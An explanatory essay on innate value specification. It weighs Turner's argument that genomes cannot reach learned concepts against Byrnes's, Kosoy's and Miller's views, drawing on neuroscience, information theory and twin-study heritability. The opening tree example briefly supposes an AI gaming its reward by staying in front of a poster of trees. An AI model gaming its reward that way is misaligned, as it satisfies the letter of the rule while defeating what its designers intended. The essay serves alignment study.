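# Innate value specification: can a mechanism fixed before learning give different minds the same values?

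## The question and the ideas it rests on

Innate value specification means settling, before a mind has learned anything, what that mind will later care about. Before training an artificial intelligence (AI) system, a programmer has to write down what it should pursue. A genome's instructions for building a brain are likewise complete at conception, before the child has learned anything, yet most people grow up to care about their families, their standing with others and fair treatment. Since 2022, a small group of AI researchers has argued over how a fixed set of instructions could produce these values.

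### Counting trees that nobody can find yet

Alex Turner, who works on AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend), illustrated the difficulty with an example. Suppose a designer wants an AI that values trees for their own sake. The designer wants its goal to depend on what it believes is out there, because a system rewarded for green and brown patches in its camera feed could satisfy the rule by staying in front of a poster of trees. As the system learns to interpret and predict its surroundings, it builds an internal representation of them, its *world model*, which with luck will come to include a concept of a tree much like a person's. So the designer plans a short rule that has the system count the trees in its world model and prefer whatever increases the count.

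The designer can't finish writing that rule because the system doesn't have a concept of a tree yet. Training will produce one as some pattern of activity, but the designer doesn't know which parts of the system will carry it or how they will encode it. Turner assumes the concept will be reasonably human-like, and the problem would exist even if the AI were going to think about trees exactly as a forester does.

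The same holds for a genome and the instruction "care about your family". A girl's DNA doesn't describe the face or voice of a brother born three years after her, and she might be adopted or blind. By the age of ten she has a concept of family, but she built it from experience, and it is stored in connections between brain cells that learning has adjusted. An instruction such as "when the cells for *family* are active, make this feel good" would have to pick out those cells years before she forms the concept.

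Death is a harder case than relatives in one respect, because relatives can be seen, heard and smelled, whereas no sense organ detects death as such. A child pieces the idea together from dead pets, stories and what adults say. Turner inferred that a genome cannot specify a circuit that fires when, and only when, its owner thinks about death.

People who write about this often use what the genome "knows" as shorthand for what its instructions can contain. The DNA sequence stays the same whatever the brain learns, so an instruction in it cannot contain the results of that learning.

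### Networks, weights and rewards

The tree example assumes a particular kind of machine. A *neural network* consists of many simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a number attached, its *weight*. A unit takes in numbers x₁, …, xₙ, multiplies each by the weight on its connection, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function f, so that its output is

f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b),

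where b is one more adjustable number. Training consists of running examples through the network, measuring how far its outputs fall from the desired ones, nudging every weight in the direction that would have made the error smaller, and doing this again a great many times. What the network has learned lies in the weights.

Before training, the designer's software sets the network's weights to random numbers. This is called *random initialisation*, and a network in this state produces noise. *Learning from scratch* is learning that starts from such a state, with connections that carry no useful information about the world. In a standard layer the units are interchangeable, so swapping two of them, along with all their connections, doesn't change what the network computes. Ten units can be arranged in 3,628,800 equivalent orders, and the random starting weights determine which one a training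 run ends up with. This matters for the tree counter because two runs on the same photographs can both learn a good tree concept but put it in different places.

Let θ be the weights after training and h the activity inside the trained network. The designer needs a function g such that g(h) is close to the number of trees the system believes there are. A g that works for one θ will generally give meaningless results for another, and the designer has to supply g before training, when θ does not yet exist.

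A network can acquire a world model by learning to predict its next sensory inputs. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022), Steven Byrnes, a physicist who turned to AI safety research, describes the human brain as cataloguing patterns in its sensory inputs, then patterns in those patterns, and so on. He calls the result a huge "unlabeled data structure", probably several gigabytes in size. It is unlabeled because nothing in it marks which patterns represent trees, as a column heading would in a programmer's database.

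Prediction alone gives a system no reason to do one thing rather than another. For that, designers use *reinforcement learning*. The learner acts, a *reward function* computes a score, and the learning algorithm makes whatever preceded a high score more likely next time. In *model-based* reinforcement learning, the learner also uses its world model to try out plans before acting on them. Somebody has to write the reward function, and what the learner comes to do depends heavily on it. Byrnes points out in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* that MuZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, would produce random moves forever if its reward function always returned zero.

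For a board game the function is easy to write, because the rules settle who has won and a few lines of code can check the final position. No rulebook keeps a running count of trees. (Whether a system comes to value the very thing that its reward function scores is another matter, and people in this debate disagree about it.)

An obvious solution is for the designer to train the network first and write the rule afterwards. Once the network has learned about trees, the designer can find its concept of a tree and attach the rule to that. Researchers may not be good enough at reading networks to do this, but a trained network at least contains something to read. It helps a great deal if learning stops before the network is used. Adam Marblestone, who heads the research organisation Convergent Research and used to work on DeepMind's neuroscience team, writes in Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of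 Neuroscience* that no present AI system can learn fully continuously, and that their store of knowledge is fixed once training ends.

*Online learning* is learning that continues while a system acts. The system's concepts keep changing, so there is never a finished network to inspect. Byrnes makes this point against people who hope that inspection will make future brain-like systems safe. Developers might have to keep pausing the system to study it again, and might then lose out to a less careful firm that let its own system run.

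People are online learners from the start. A reader's comment on Byrnes's essay gives the example of a parent's attachment, which first forms around the look of a baby and then has to keep tracking the child as the child changes over the years and the parent's own way of representing the world shifts. A rule in the genome has to be written before any of this learning begins, because no one edits a person's DNA later to add what she has learned, such as who her family is.

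### Brains and genomes

The *cortex* is the folded outer sheet of the human brain, and most of what people call thinking depends on it. The older, smaller structures beneath it include the *brainstem*, which joins the brain to the spinal cord, and the *hypothalamus*, a region at the base of the brain that regulates hunger, body temperature and much else.

Byrnes uses hunger to show what built-in logic in the brain might look like. On his reading of the research, one population of hypothalamic neurons responds when the body is short of food. These cells produce the sensation of hunger, start rewarding the cortex for getting food, and turn down fertility, growth and sensitivity to pain. This response doesn't have to be learned, and it doesn't depend on a concept such as lunch.

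Byrnes divides the whole brain along these lines. His *Learning Subsystem*, mainly the cortex and the striatum (a structure beneath the cortex that is important for learning from reward), starts from scratch. His *Steering Subsystem*, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, holds the innate logic and supplies the rewards. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* he hypothesises that more than 90 per cent of the brain learns from scratch. Other researchers reject the division. The disagreement matters because a cortex that started with some concepts already in place would be a poor match for a randomly initialised network.

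If one accepts the division, the tree example applies almost exactly to family. The concept of family forms in the cortex, but the rule that makes family matter has to start from the hypothalamus or brainstem, and the genome doesn't specify where in the cortex that rule should get its input.

In the biological case, natural selection produced the rule, and selection acts on genomes. A mutation alters a protein, or when and where cells make it. That may change how a brain grows or how readily it learns, which may change how the animal behaves and, through that, how many of its offspring survive. Selection does not act directly on thoughts at any step in this chain. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) describes the cycle for one generation of animals. They are born, go through billions of learning steps between them, and die, and everything they learned is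 lost. The lasting change is a slight shift in the balance of traits, because some animals left more offspring than others.

A mother's concept of family never enters her daughter's genome. She can teach her daughter about the family, but the daughter has to learn it in her own cortex and in her own way.

Selection had one advantage over a programmer, the number of attempts it could make. A genome whose carriers happen to look after their children will spread, even if no engineer could have predicted that it would work or could explain why it does. A designer building a single very capable AI can plan ahead, which selection cannot, but may get few tries.

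### Two claims and a further question

In his series, published in early 2022, Byrnes described the puzzle as a "symbol grounding problem" and asked how hard-wired circuits for social feelings can respond to the right concepts when the brain learns those concepts only during life. Turner's essay with the tree example followed on 7 July 2022, according to *The heritability of human values*, a critique of his views from behaviour genetics. The puzzle reached a much larger audience when Ilya Sutskever, the AI researcher who started the company SSI, called it "really mysterious how evolution encodes high-level desires" on the Dwarkesh Podcast. That conversation also prompted a forum post, *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever’s November 2025 interview*. Marblestone took up "Ilya's question" in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, an episode of the same podcast dated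 30 December 2025, and offered Byrnes's theory as a possible answer.

These exchanges contain two opposing claims. The first, Turner's, is that instructions fixed before learning cannot refer to concepts that have not yet formed, so a genome cannot directly specify that a person will care about family, fear death or want to rank above a neighbour. At most, it can set the learning rules, the rewards and the brain's initial layout, from which these values must develop. If this is true of genomes, a programmer who starts with an untrained network faces much the same limit.

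The second claim is that evolution did build in such values. People very reliably care about how others see them, including many people whose minds work unusually in other ways. Sutskever feels strongly that these social desires are "baked in", though he knows of no satisfactory explanation of how evolution did this.

Turner and Sutskever both accept that nearly all people end up caring about others. Turner counted this as a puzzle that his own argument leaves unsolved, since he argues that no built-in circuit can detect thoughts about other people and reward them. Sutskever concludes from the same fact that some mechanism must exist. Part of their disagreement may be about what "specify" means. A genome that reliably but indirectly leads to a value has specified it in the sense of producing that result, though not in the sense of encoding the value directly.

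Even if everyone agreed on how the human case works, it would remain an open question whether a mechanism fixed before learning could give the same values to minds that learn different concepts. Humans already provide a fair test. Much the same genome builds brains in forager bands and in cities, in sighted people and in people blind from birth, and some of these people learn concepts, such as that of a podcast, that no ancestor had any use for. Concepts also change within one life. A child who loves a dog usually still loves it after learning that dogs are made of cells.

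But all these minds run on human brains, with similar senses and built-in reactions, and they mostly grow up among other people. A designer of AI systems might want one rule to work in networks that share none of this. Such networks have different senses and training data, and they may sort the world into categories no person uses and keep revising those categories after the designer has stopped checking.

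## What counts as specifying a value in advance

Turner uses "directly" narrowly when he denies that a genome can directly specify a fear of death. Only a circuit that fires for thoughts of death and nothing else would count. A circuit that responds to the smell of decay wouldn't, because a gardener can smell decaying compost without thinking about death, and a patient can think about death in a clean room.

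*Indirect specification* is a looser kind, which Turner accepts: the genome sets up the learning, and the value reliably develops from it. Turner thinks the genome helps specify the entire adult brain this way, including its concepts, much as a programmer helps specify a trained network by choosing the training algorithm and dataset.

### Edges, sunk costs and hunger

Whether a feature counts as directly specified by the genome doesn't depend on how many people have it. Practically every sighted person has cells that respond to edges, meaning borders between light and dark, in the area of cortex that first receives signals from the eyes. Turner thinks the brain learns these edge detectors. He compares them with the curve detectors in artificial vision networks, which no designer writes in and which the networks acquire because detecting curves helps with visual tasks. If the brain turned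 out to build its edge detectors before any learning, they would count as directly specified under his distinction.

The sunk-cost bias, the tendency to continue with something because one has already paid for it, is harder to classify. An example is sitting through a bad film because one bought a ticket. Turner would call the bias directly specified if the genome laid down circuitry that will eventually fire in sunk-cost situations and influence the decision. He calls it indirectly specified if the genome lays down only broad wiring, some rewards and a learning process, and the brain later develops the bias. The word "eventually" blurs this distinction, because a learning process that reliably produces such a circuit also ends with the circuit firing in those situations. The distinction must therefore depend on whether the genome's instructions pick out that circuit in particular. Turner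 later wrote that he wished he had been more explicit.

There may be nothing for a circuit to detect when people honour sunk costs. A reader of Turner's essay suggested that people do this because brains have limited computing power and fail to imagine the alternatives. Turner replied that limited computing power is compatible with so many kinds of behaviour that it hardly explains this one.

The genome can directly specify a drive, such as hunger, without directly specifying a value that attaches to a learned concept. The built-in hunger cells that Byrnes describes respond to a state of the body and don't depend on any learned concept, so they aren't a counterexample to Turner. A person who longs for his grandmother's dumplings, however, had to learn about dumplings and about his grandmother. Turner grants that the genome can access signals that arrive at predictable places, and he doesn't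 object to a built-in detector for cute faces connected to the cells that carry signals out of the eye.

### A dispute about wording?

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, doubted that the distinction between direct and indirect specification reflects a real disagreement. He wrote that someone else might consider the methods Turner's side called roundabout to be direct specification, and he found it hard to tell whether he disagreed with their views or only with how they presented them. He also expected strong words such as "inaccessible" and "intractable" to mislead people on such a complicated topic.

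Suppose a girl is born with a detector for baby-like faces and a reward for looking at them, and comes to love her little brother. Someone could call her love directly specified, disagreeing with Turner, and still agree with him about every cell in her brain. Turner answered Ngo by pointing to his definition of the death circuit, though he conceded that it "still leaves some room to wonder".

Another reader proposed defining specification by its effects rather than by wiring. If there could be a gene whose only effect detectable without a brain scan was to make its carriers think differently about seeking power, that would show that genes have fine-grained control over power-seeking, however long the chain of causes. The reader admitted that it would be hard to verify that the gene did nothing else.

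Quintin Pope, who developed these ideas with Turner, agreed that genes can influence how much power people seek. He wanted to know how, because he hoped to copy the method in AI systems. That is a good reason to keep the distinction despite Ngo's objection. An engineer could try something similar now if evolution worked through rewards and learning, but if it worked through a circuit that finds a learned concept wherever it forms, the engineer would first have to discover how the circuit finds it.

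### Splitting the credit between genomes and environments

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, thought that "directly specified" was ill-defined. Whether A specifies B depends on the encoding, and if nobody fixes the encoding, any A can specify any B. If two friends agree that "seven" stands for the full text of *Hamlet*, one can send the other the play in a single word, but only because their agreement already contains the text.

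Algorithmic information theory offers one way out, which is to ask for the length of the shortest program that produces B when given A. Kosoy thought that the case of brains allowed something more concrete. Let G be the set of possible genomes, E the set of environments and B the set of brains. Development is then a function

f: G × E → B,

which takes a genome g and an environment e and returns the brain that grows from them. A second function, h: B → P, reads off whichever property of the brain is of interest, such as whether its owner cares about fairness. Now one can ask how much information g carries about h(f(g, e)), and how much e carries.

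The usual measure is *mutual information*. The uncertainty of a quantity Y, in bits, is H(Y) = −Σ p log₂ p, where the sum runs over Y's possible values and p is the probability of each. The mutual information between X and Y is H(Y) − H(Y|X), the average amount by which learning X reduces uncertainty about Y.

This example combines two equally common genomes with four equally common environments at random. The entries below are invented, and each shows whether the resulting adult cares strongly about fairness.

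| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 | Environment 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genome A | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Genome B | yes | no | no | no |

Half of the eight combinations give "yes", so the initial uncertainty is 1 bit. Someone who knows only the genome can guess right three times out of four, which leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty, so the genome supplies 0.19 bits. Someone who knows only the environment can be sure of the answer in environments 1 and 4 but has even odds of guessing right in 2 and 3. That leaves an average uncertainty of 0.5 bits, so the environment supplies 0.5 bits. Together they supply 0.69 bits. Only someone who knows both the genome and the environment gets the remaining 0.31 bits, and there is no natural way to credit that part to one or the other.

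The answer also depends on who is in the sample. If everyone in the sample lived in environment 2, the genome would supply the whole bit and the environment would supply none of it, although development would work exactly as before.

Something like this may have happened with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. For years it was a standard example of perception that experience cannot change. In the 1960s Segall and colleagues measured the illusion in 16 societies. American undergraduates needed one line to be about a fifth longer than the other before the two looked equal, while San foragers in the Kalahari showed no measurable illusion. The researchers suspected that people learn to see the illusion by growing up among rooms and furniture with square corners. The groups may also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't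 prove this explanation, but a psychologist who tested only Americans would have had little reason to think of it.

Mutual information has a serious drawback as a measure of innate values. If every entry in the table were "yes", there would be no initial uncertainty, so neither the genome nor the environment could provide any information. The measure would therefore attribute a value that everyone shares, such as caring about one's family, to neither genes nor upbringing.

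Kosoy suggested a better measure: how hard it is to change the property by changing g compared with changing e. One can gauge the difficulty by the fraction of inputs that give the desired result. Suppose that, of all the ways to scramble a human genome and still get a living creature, 1 in 100 yields one that cares about its family. Suppose also that, with an ordinary genome, 95 in 100 survivable environments yield a person who does. Choosing a genome that gives this result then takes log₂(100), or about 6.6 bits, while choosing an environment that does takes about 0.07 bits. On these made-up figures, the genome accounts for nearly all of the bits needed to specify the value.

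She tentatively thinks that genes account for most of it, since people are broadly similar to one another. Children who grow up without human company have severe mental problems, but she guesses that this is mainly because they can't think in language, rather than because they lack values. She also suspects, though she is unsure, that people mostly follow social incentives and don't permanently absorb their culture's values.

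Her formalisation replaces a vague question with one that can be answered, at least in principle, but it differs from Turner's question. The figure would be 6.6 bits whether a genome supplied the information through a circuit that recognises thoughts of family or through a handful of rewards that steer learning in the right direction.

### Pecking chicks

Zoologists and psychologists had a similar dispute over the word "innate" in the 1950s. Konrad Lorenz, a founder of ethology (the biological study of animal behaviour), drew a sharp line between innate and learned behaviour. As Brigandt explains in *The instinct concept of the early Konrad Lorenz*, Lorenz held that instinctive behaviour patterns are rigid and that experience doesn't modify them as an animal grows up. An obvious example was a newly hatched chick that pecks at grain, since it might need to mature a little but doesn't have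 to be taught.

The American psychologist Daniel Lehrman attacked this view in 1953. He drew on work by Zing-Yang Kuo, who had watched chick embryos develop inside the egg and traced pecking back to movements they made there. Early on, the beating heart rocks the embryo's head. Later the embryo bends its head when touched, and later still it opens its bill as it nods and swallows the fluid that gets in. The parts of a peck therefore develop gradually before hatching. Lehrman argued that calling pecking innate adds nothing to our understanding of how it develops and tends to stop people from investigating. Another psychologist, Beach, remarked that people tend to be most confident that a behaviour is innate when researchers have studied its development least.

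The two camps met in Paris the following year. Kohn's *A Discussion on Instinct, Paris, 1954* (2024) describes the underlying rivalry between Lorenz and T. C. Schneirla, Lehrman's doctoral adviser. Schneirla thought the idea of innate instincts misrepresented development, while Lorenz thought it was essential to understanding the evolution of behaviour. Many ethologists later treated innate and learned as the ends of a continuum, but Lorenz never gave up his dichotomy.

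Kosoy's notation helps show how both men could have been partly right. Eggs are much alike, so E varies little and a chick's genome reliably leads to pecking, which is what matters to someone who studies selection. Lehrman cared about what happens inside f, where the heartbeat and the fluid help produce the pecking.

Turner cited Lehrman's argument in August 2022, when his estimate of the chance that the genome has access to several interesting mental events fell from about 8 per cent to 3. The argument supports him only weakly. It shows that calling a behaviour innate doesn't explain it, but a chick's pecking could develop in a complicated way in the egg and still depend on a circuit that forms without any learning about the outside world.

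The philosopher André Ariew defends a stricter sense of "innate" based on *canalisation*, a term from the biologist C. H. Waddington. A trait is canalised, and on this account innate, to the extent that it develops across a wide range of environments. In terms of Kosoy's function, a value is more innate the less h(f(g, e)) changes when e varies and g is fixed. A trait can therefore be both innate and learned. Care for family would qualify even if every child learned it from experience, but so would the belief that water is wet, which is awkward for the account. Canalisation therefore comes close to what Turner means by indirect specification, and doesn't help to establish the direct kind.

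### Miller's case from genetics

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller believes that behaviour genetics has already refuted Turner. His October 2022 critique targeted *shard theory*, an account of human values that Pope and Turner had based partly on the argument about the genome. According to shard theory, a person's values are learned tendencies that become active in particular situations, and they develop from fairly crude reward circuitry specified by the genome. Miller regarded this as a new version of the blank slate, the old idea that very little in the mind is innate.

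One critic of the claim that a genome can't scan a brain for the concept of death objected that genomes never need to scan anything. A mutation builds a slightly different body, and if that body works better, the mutation spreads. If the need to scan were a real obstacle, he argued, there could be no genetic design for a spine, a heart or a retina either.

The comparison with the heart misses Turner's point. Pope replied that the problem is how a fixed circuit, once built, can connect with a learned world model. A heart doesn't have this problem, because earlier steps of development have already set the positions of the cells that form it.

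Miller's main evidence is the *heritability* of values. The heritability of a trait is the share of its variation in a population that goes with genetic differences between the people in it:

heritability = genetic variance ÷ total variance.

Heritability runs from 0 to 1. In *Heritability*, Byrnes imagines a world where everybody has the same DNA. Eye colour would vary much less than it does now, height somewhat less, and native language just as much. So eye colour has high heritability, height medium, and native language zero.

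Most estimates come from twins. Identical twins share nearly all their DNA, while fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. Geneticists divide the variance into three parts: a for genes whose effects add up, c for the surroundings siblings share, and u for everything else, including measurement error. On the simplest assumptions, identical twins correlate at a + c and fraternal twins at a/2 + c, so a is twice the difference between the two correlations. If a questionnaire about politics produced correlations of 0.5 and 0.3, a would be 0.4, c 0.1 and u 0.5.

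Miller cites a 2015 meta-analysis of 17,804 human traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins, which found an average heritability of 0.49. The family environment that siblings share typically had a negligible effect. He puts heritability at about 40 per cent both for political values, including conservatism and trust in government, and for the five main dimensions of personality. He also lists religiosity, sensitivity to injustice, sexual jealousy and vegetarianism as values with mild to moderate heritability.

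These figures are less precise than they look, and the likely errors run in both directions. People tend to marry people like themselves, which makes fraternal twins more alike genetically than the model assumes. The model wrongly attributes this extra similarity to upbringing, so it understates the influence of genes. In *Highlights From The Comments On Missing Heritability*, Sasha Gusev, a leading critic of twin studies, notes that twin models also count interactions between genes and the shared environment as heritability, which overstates that influence. In the fairness table above, this would attribute to the genome some of the 0.31 bits that belong to neither the genome nor the environment alone.

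Genes can also affect a trait in combination. Fraternal twins share about half of their genes but only about a quarter of the pairs of genes. Suppose that half the variance in a trait came entirely from pairs of genes acting together, and none from upbringing. Identical twins would then correlate at 0.5 and fraternal twins at 0.125. The formula would give a = 0.75 and c = −0.25, but a share of variance can't be negative. Byrnes thinks such combinations are important for personality and much of behaviour. He believes they explain most of the gap between twin studies of personality and studies that add up the measured effects of individual DNA variants, which can account for far less of the variance.

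Even if the true heritability of political values were half of what Miller reports, genes would still influence those values, and any theory of how values form has to allow for that.

### Learned values can be heritable

Pope agreed with Miller about the figures. Before seeing Miller's list, his rough guess was that genes account for about 50 per cent of the variance in a typical trait, including values. He saw no conflict with shard theory because he expected reward circuitry to differ between people. He pointed to the domestication of foxes, which breeders could not have achieved unless foxes varied genetically in what they found rewarding.

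In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, Byrnes argues that if people learn their goals by reinforcement, we should expect personality to be heritable and parents to have little lasting influence on it. Each child has an internal reward function, which differs from other children's partly for genetic reasons. As she tries out friends, jobs and places to live over the years, she settles into the ways of thinking and acting that her reward function favours.

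Byrnes imagines a child who enjoys defiant thoughts. She might have 3,000 of them in a day, and each brings its reward at exactly the right moment. Her parents can't do much about this, because they don't control that reward. They can praise her a few times a day, but they often don't know what she was thinking, and she may not care for the praise.

The same reasoning answers another of Miller's objections. He expected heritability to fall with age if genes only set up some rewards before birth and everything else came from experience, but it often rises. For intelligence he cites figures of about 20 per cent in infancy and 80 per cent in adulthood, and one study found that the heritability of helpful behaviour rose between the ages of two and seven. Pope observed that artificial learners follow the same pattern. A new one acts at random, whatever its reward function, and the reward function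 influences its behaviour more as training continues. Byrnes imagined a girl whose reward function disposes her to like authoritarian ideas. If she grows up without hearing any, she won't be an authoritarian child, but she will probably come across them as an adult and find them appealing. He admits that he doesn't know what kind of reward function could have that effect, so the main part of the explanation is still missing for political values.

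Miller has a broader objection to calling all this learning. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two founders of evolutionary psychology, argued that a genome can leave out anything the surroundings reliably supply. A child's brain doesn't need a complete theory of gravity at birth, because things will fall wherever she grows up. Miller adds that lungs grow properly only in air with the right mix of gases, yet it would be odd to say they learn their shape from the air. The comparison works well for gravity but less well for family, because healthy lungs turn out much the same everywhere, while different people's concepts of family contain different faces.

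### What a heritability figure leaves out

Moore and Shenk (2016) use eye colour to explain why heritability can't reveal a mechanism. High heritability means that differences in DNA account for differences in eye colour within a group. It doesn't show how, or even whether, DNA produces the colour of anyone's eyes.

The path from gene to behaviour can be long and can involve other people. Byrnes repeats an example from the sociologist Christopher Jencks, who imagined a society that despises red-haired children. Their families neglect them, their schools discriminate against them, and they end up with low IQ scores. The genes for red hair would then look like genes for low intelligence. A commenter on Byrnes's essay about reinforcement gives a milder example. Someone with genes for a small, weak body has more to fear from aggressive people, and may learn to be more anxious than a stronger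 person would. Twin studies would correctly count that anxiety as heritable, even though no gene built a circuit for fearing bullies.

So the heritability of conservatism is compatible with a built-in detector for conservative ideas, with a reward function that happens to make order and familiarity pleasant, and with effects of appearance or physical strength that have nothing to do with politics. The results Miller cites are also far from the isolated effect that Turner's reader asked for. Miller himself says that thousands of variants with tiny effects contribute to each trait, and that each gene influences many traits. Many genes may help to build a dedicated circuit, so this doesn't rule one out, but it isn't evidence for one either.

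Twin studies also tend to compare people within one culture, so they can't detect the influence of anything the whole culture shares. Byrnes mentions how much American opinion on gay marriage has changed within living memory. Americans' genes barely changed in that time. Twin studies before and after the change could both have found attitudes to be 40 per cent heritable, even though the average attitude was very different.

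Heritability is least informative about values that nearly everyone shares, which are the values at issue here. People have two arms because of their genes, yet the number of arms has low heritability, because hardly anyone differs and most of those who do lost an arm in an accident. Suppose psychologists scored people's care for their own children from 0 to 100, and everyone fell between 94 and 96 depending on their mood that day. Heritability would be near zero. If everyone scored exactly 95, heritability would be undefined, because the formula would divide zero by zero.

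A comparison between species would be more useful in such a case. Cod release their eggs into the sea and don't care for their young, and no upbringing would change that. The human genome must therefore contribute a great deal to parental love. It could do so through a circuit that recognises thoughts about one's own child, which Turner thinks the genome can't specify, or through rewards for simpler things, such as the sight and smell of a baby, from which the love then develops.

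## The argument that the genome cannot reach learned concepts

Turner's case against a circuit that recognises thoughts about one's own child, or about death, is in his essay *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*. He doesn't number his premises, but the argument goes like this:

1. People learn abstract concepts, such as death and family, during their lives.
2. A learned concept doesn't form at a predictable *neural address*, which is the place in the brain, or the pattern of activity, that carries it.
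3. Circuitry fixed before learning can read only from predictable addresses.
4. So the genome can't directly specify circuitry that responds to these concepts, and can't directly specify values defined in terms of them.

He calls the obstacle *information inaccessibility*.

In a comment on *The heritability of human values*, Byrnes imagines that thoughts of death always involve neurons number 89,642 and 976,387 in the temporal lobe, a region at the side of the brain. The genome could then wire those two neurons to the hypothalamus, and everyone would be born ready to fear death. Byrnes finds this implausible. Most people may keep the concept in the same part of the temporal lobe, perhaps even within the same millimetre, but a cubic millimetre of cortex contains thousands of neurons. People also conceive of death differently. Some cultures might have two concepts where others have one, and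 small children have none.

### What a built-in circuit could detect

Turner lists eleven things that he thinks no directly specified circuit can detect. They include a person's thoughts about her family, seeking power or cheating on a partner, and her belief that someone is scamming her or has higher status than she does.

Power-seeking, fraud and high status have no characteristic look or sound. A general who postpones an election and a student who volunteers to keep the minutes may both be seeking power. A buyer who pays £500 for a painting may have found a bargain or fallen for a fraud, depending on what the seller told her and whether it was true. High status is marked by a crown in one place and a grey T-shirt in another. A circuit could recognise any of these only by using what the person has learned.

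The cute-face detector that Turner accepts is different, because the cells that carry signals out of the eye develop in much the same position in every sighted baby. A circuit attached to them could release a reward in response to large eyes and round cheeks. It would also respond to a doll, but that doesn't count against his argument, because he never claimed that it would detect babies as such.

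The *framing effect*, in which people choose differently when a surgeon quotes a 90 per cent survival rate rather than a 10 per cent death rate, is one of a few items that don't fit the list well. Turner denies that the genome can build a circuit that detects a choice involving probabilities and then applies the effect. But the effect needs no such circuit if it is a by-product of how people process descriptions. The argument matters most for values such as loyalty to family, where something in the brain does seem to respond to the concept.

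### From inaccessible concepts to simple machinery

Turner infers that if the genome can set only learning rules, rewards and an initial layout, then the innate machinery is relatively simple and people's more complicated values come from learning. He means simple compared with a built-in detector of high status. The code for a machine-learning experiment is simple in the same sense, since it is far shorter than a description of the network it trains.

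Byrnes estimates that describing the brain's innate reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of informal computer code, while describing everything one adult likes and wants would take millions or billions. Humans have roughly 25,000 genes and 100 trillion connections between brain cells. Byrnes likes Ghirardelli chocolate, the Charles River and his neighbour Dani, and says he could name 5,000 more such things. Nobody supposes there is a gene for each. Genes for taste probably contribute to his liking for the chocolate, and a first kiss by the river would have made him like the river a bit more.

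Unlike Turner and Pope, Byrnes wouldn't call the reward circuitry "crude". It can be intricate and still be much simpler than the desires it helps to produce. Turner's argument rules out circuitry that responds to learned concepts, but a genome could still build very elaborate circuitry that responds only to the senses and the state of the body.

When nearly everyone has a trait, people often take that as evidence that evolution hard-wired it. Turner mocked this inference with an example from AI. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, is bad at telling whether a string of digits contains an odd or even number of ones. This weakness arose from training without anyone planning it, but by the same reasoning, one would conclude that GPT-3's designers had built in machinery to cause it.

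Miller thought Turner was making what Richard Dawkins called an argument from failure of imagination. Genes build hands, even though it is hard to picture how they do that either. Animals also track what matters to their survival very well. Jumping spiders have extra eyes that detect predators behind them, and Miller said that these eyes, in a functional sense, hard-code a fear of death.

Turner answered with a hypothetical case in which adult frogs learn that a certain undercurrent is deadly, but the undercurrent leaves no sign that a built-in circuit could detect. Selection might then be unable to produce frogs with an innate fear of it. A biologist would notice the hundred dangers to which frogs are well adapted and wouldn't think to look for the one adaptation they lack.

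This is a reasonable answer to Miller, but it also weakens Turner's position. If animals would look much the same whether or not genomes could reach learned concepts, then we can't conclude from observing animals that genomes can't reach them.

### Does the conclusion follow?

Neuroscientists can test the first two premises by finding out how much of the brain's layout exists before learning. Turner thinks the cortex probably learns from scratch, but his argument doesn't strictly depend on this, because a cortex could start with a good deal of useful structure and still put the concept of death somewhere unpredictable.

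The argument is weakest at its third premise, though that premise looks more like a matter of logic. A will can instruct the executor to find a grandchild who hasn't been born yet, even though it can't give her address. Similarly, a genome might build a circuit that learns which cells to read from. The circuit could start with weak connections to a large part of the cortex, then strengthen whichever ones are active when some built-in detector fires. After enough experience, it would read from the right cells, even though the genome never specified their location.

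In symbols, let b stand for a brain that a given genome could grow into, and let a(b) be the address of the concept of death in that brain. The second premise says that

no single address a satisfies a(b) = a for every b.

The conclusion requires something stronger, which is that

no single procedure s, fixed before learning, satisfies s(b) = a(b) for every b.

The first statement doesn't imply the second. If the third premise means only that a fixed wire can't reach a moving target, it is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow. If it means that no fixed procedure can find the target, the conclusion follows, but the premise assumes most of what Turner set out to show.

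Turner told a critic that some genotypes, possibly extremely complicated ones, would in theory give a built-in circuit access to concepts such as death. He compared these genetic schemes to AI alignment proposals that nobody can immediately refute but that usually fail when someone tries them.

The example of being cheated shows why Turner is doubtful. The searching circuit needs a *proxy*, an easily detected cue that usually accompanies the thing that matters. One candidate he considered for being cheated was the bodily signs of anger. But people also get angry at jammed drawers, and they usually have to realise they have been cheated before they get angry about it, so the proxy would depend on the recognition it was supposed to explain.

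He also considered a circuit that finds concepts by their relative positions. If edge detectors always formed in one place, shape detectors in another, and the concept of a person at a reliable distance from both, the genome could specify that distance. However, the brains of people born blind are organised quite differently, so the circuit would search the wrong place, but blind people still care about others. One reader was not persuaded, because a difference in physical layout might not affect the process that finds the concept. The objection from blindness also applies only to circuits that find concepts by position.

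So the argument is better read as a claim about what is likely. On this reading, a directly specified fear of death is improbable to the extent that circuits that search for concepts are hard to build or unreliable.

### Three possibilities

Turner presents a three-way choice, of which he says at least one option must be true:

- Engineers can overcome information inaccessibility in AI systems, and the genome has already overcome it in people.
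- The genome overcomes it in some way that engineers can't copy.
- The genome can't directly address the vast majority of interesting mental events, concepts and properties.

He believes the third, and thinks that either the first or the third would matter enormously for AI alignment. If the first is true, every human brain contains a working method for attaching goals to learned concepts, and researchers could try to copy it. If the third is true, people came to care about their families without any circuit that addresses the concept of family, so perhaps an AI system could also acquire good values without such a circuit. The second would be much less useful to an engineer.

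The options cover the possibilities, because if the third is false, the genome reaches more than a small minority of such concepts, and engineers either can or can't copy how it does so. But the options don't exclude one another, because the third covers only the "vast majority" of concepts. All three would be partly right if, out of 100 concepts that matter to human values, the genome reached three by a method engineers could copy and two by a method they couldn't, and left the other 95 to learning.

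Several readers held mixed views of this kind. One thought that the genome reaches about half of Turner's list, including power, family and status, through rough proxies, and that the first and third options are both partly true. Another chose the second option, although he expected the genome to hard-code only a few things. Turner asked whether this was really the third option with a few exceptions, which seems right.

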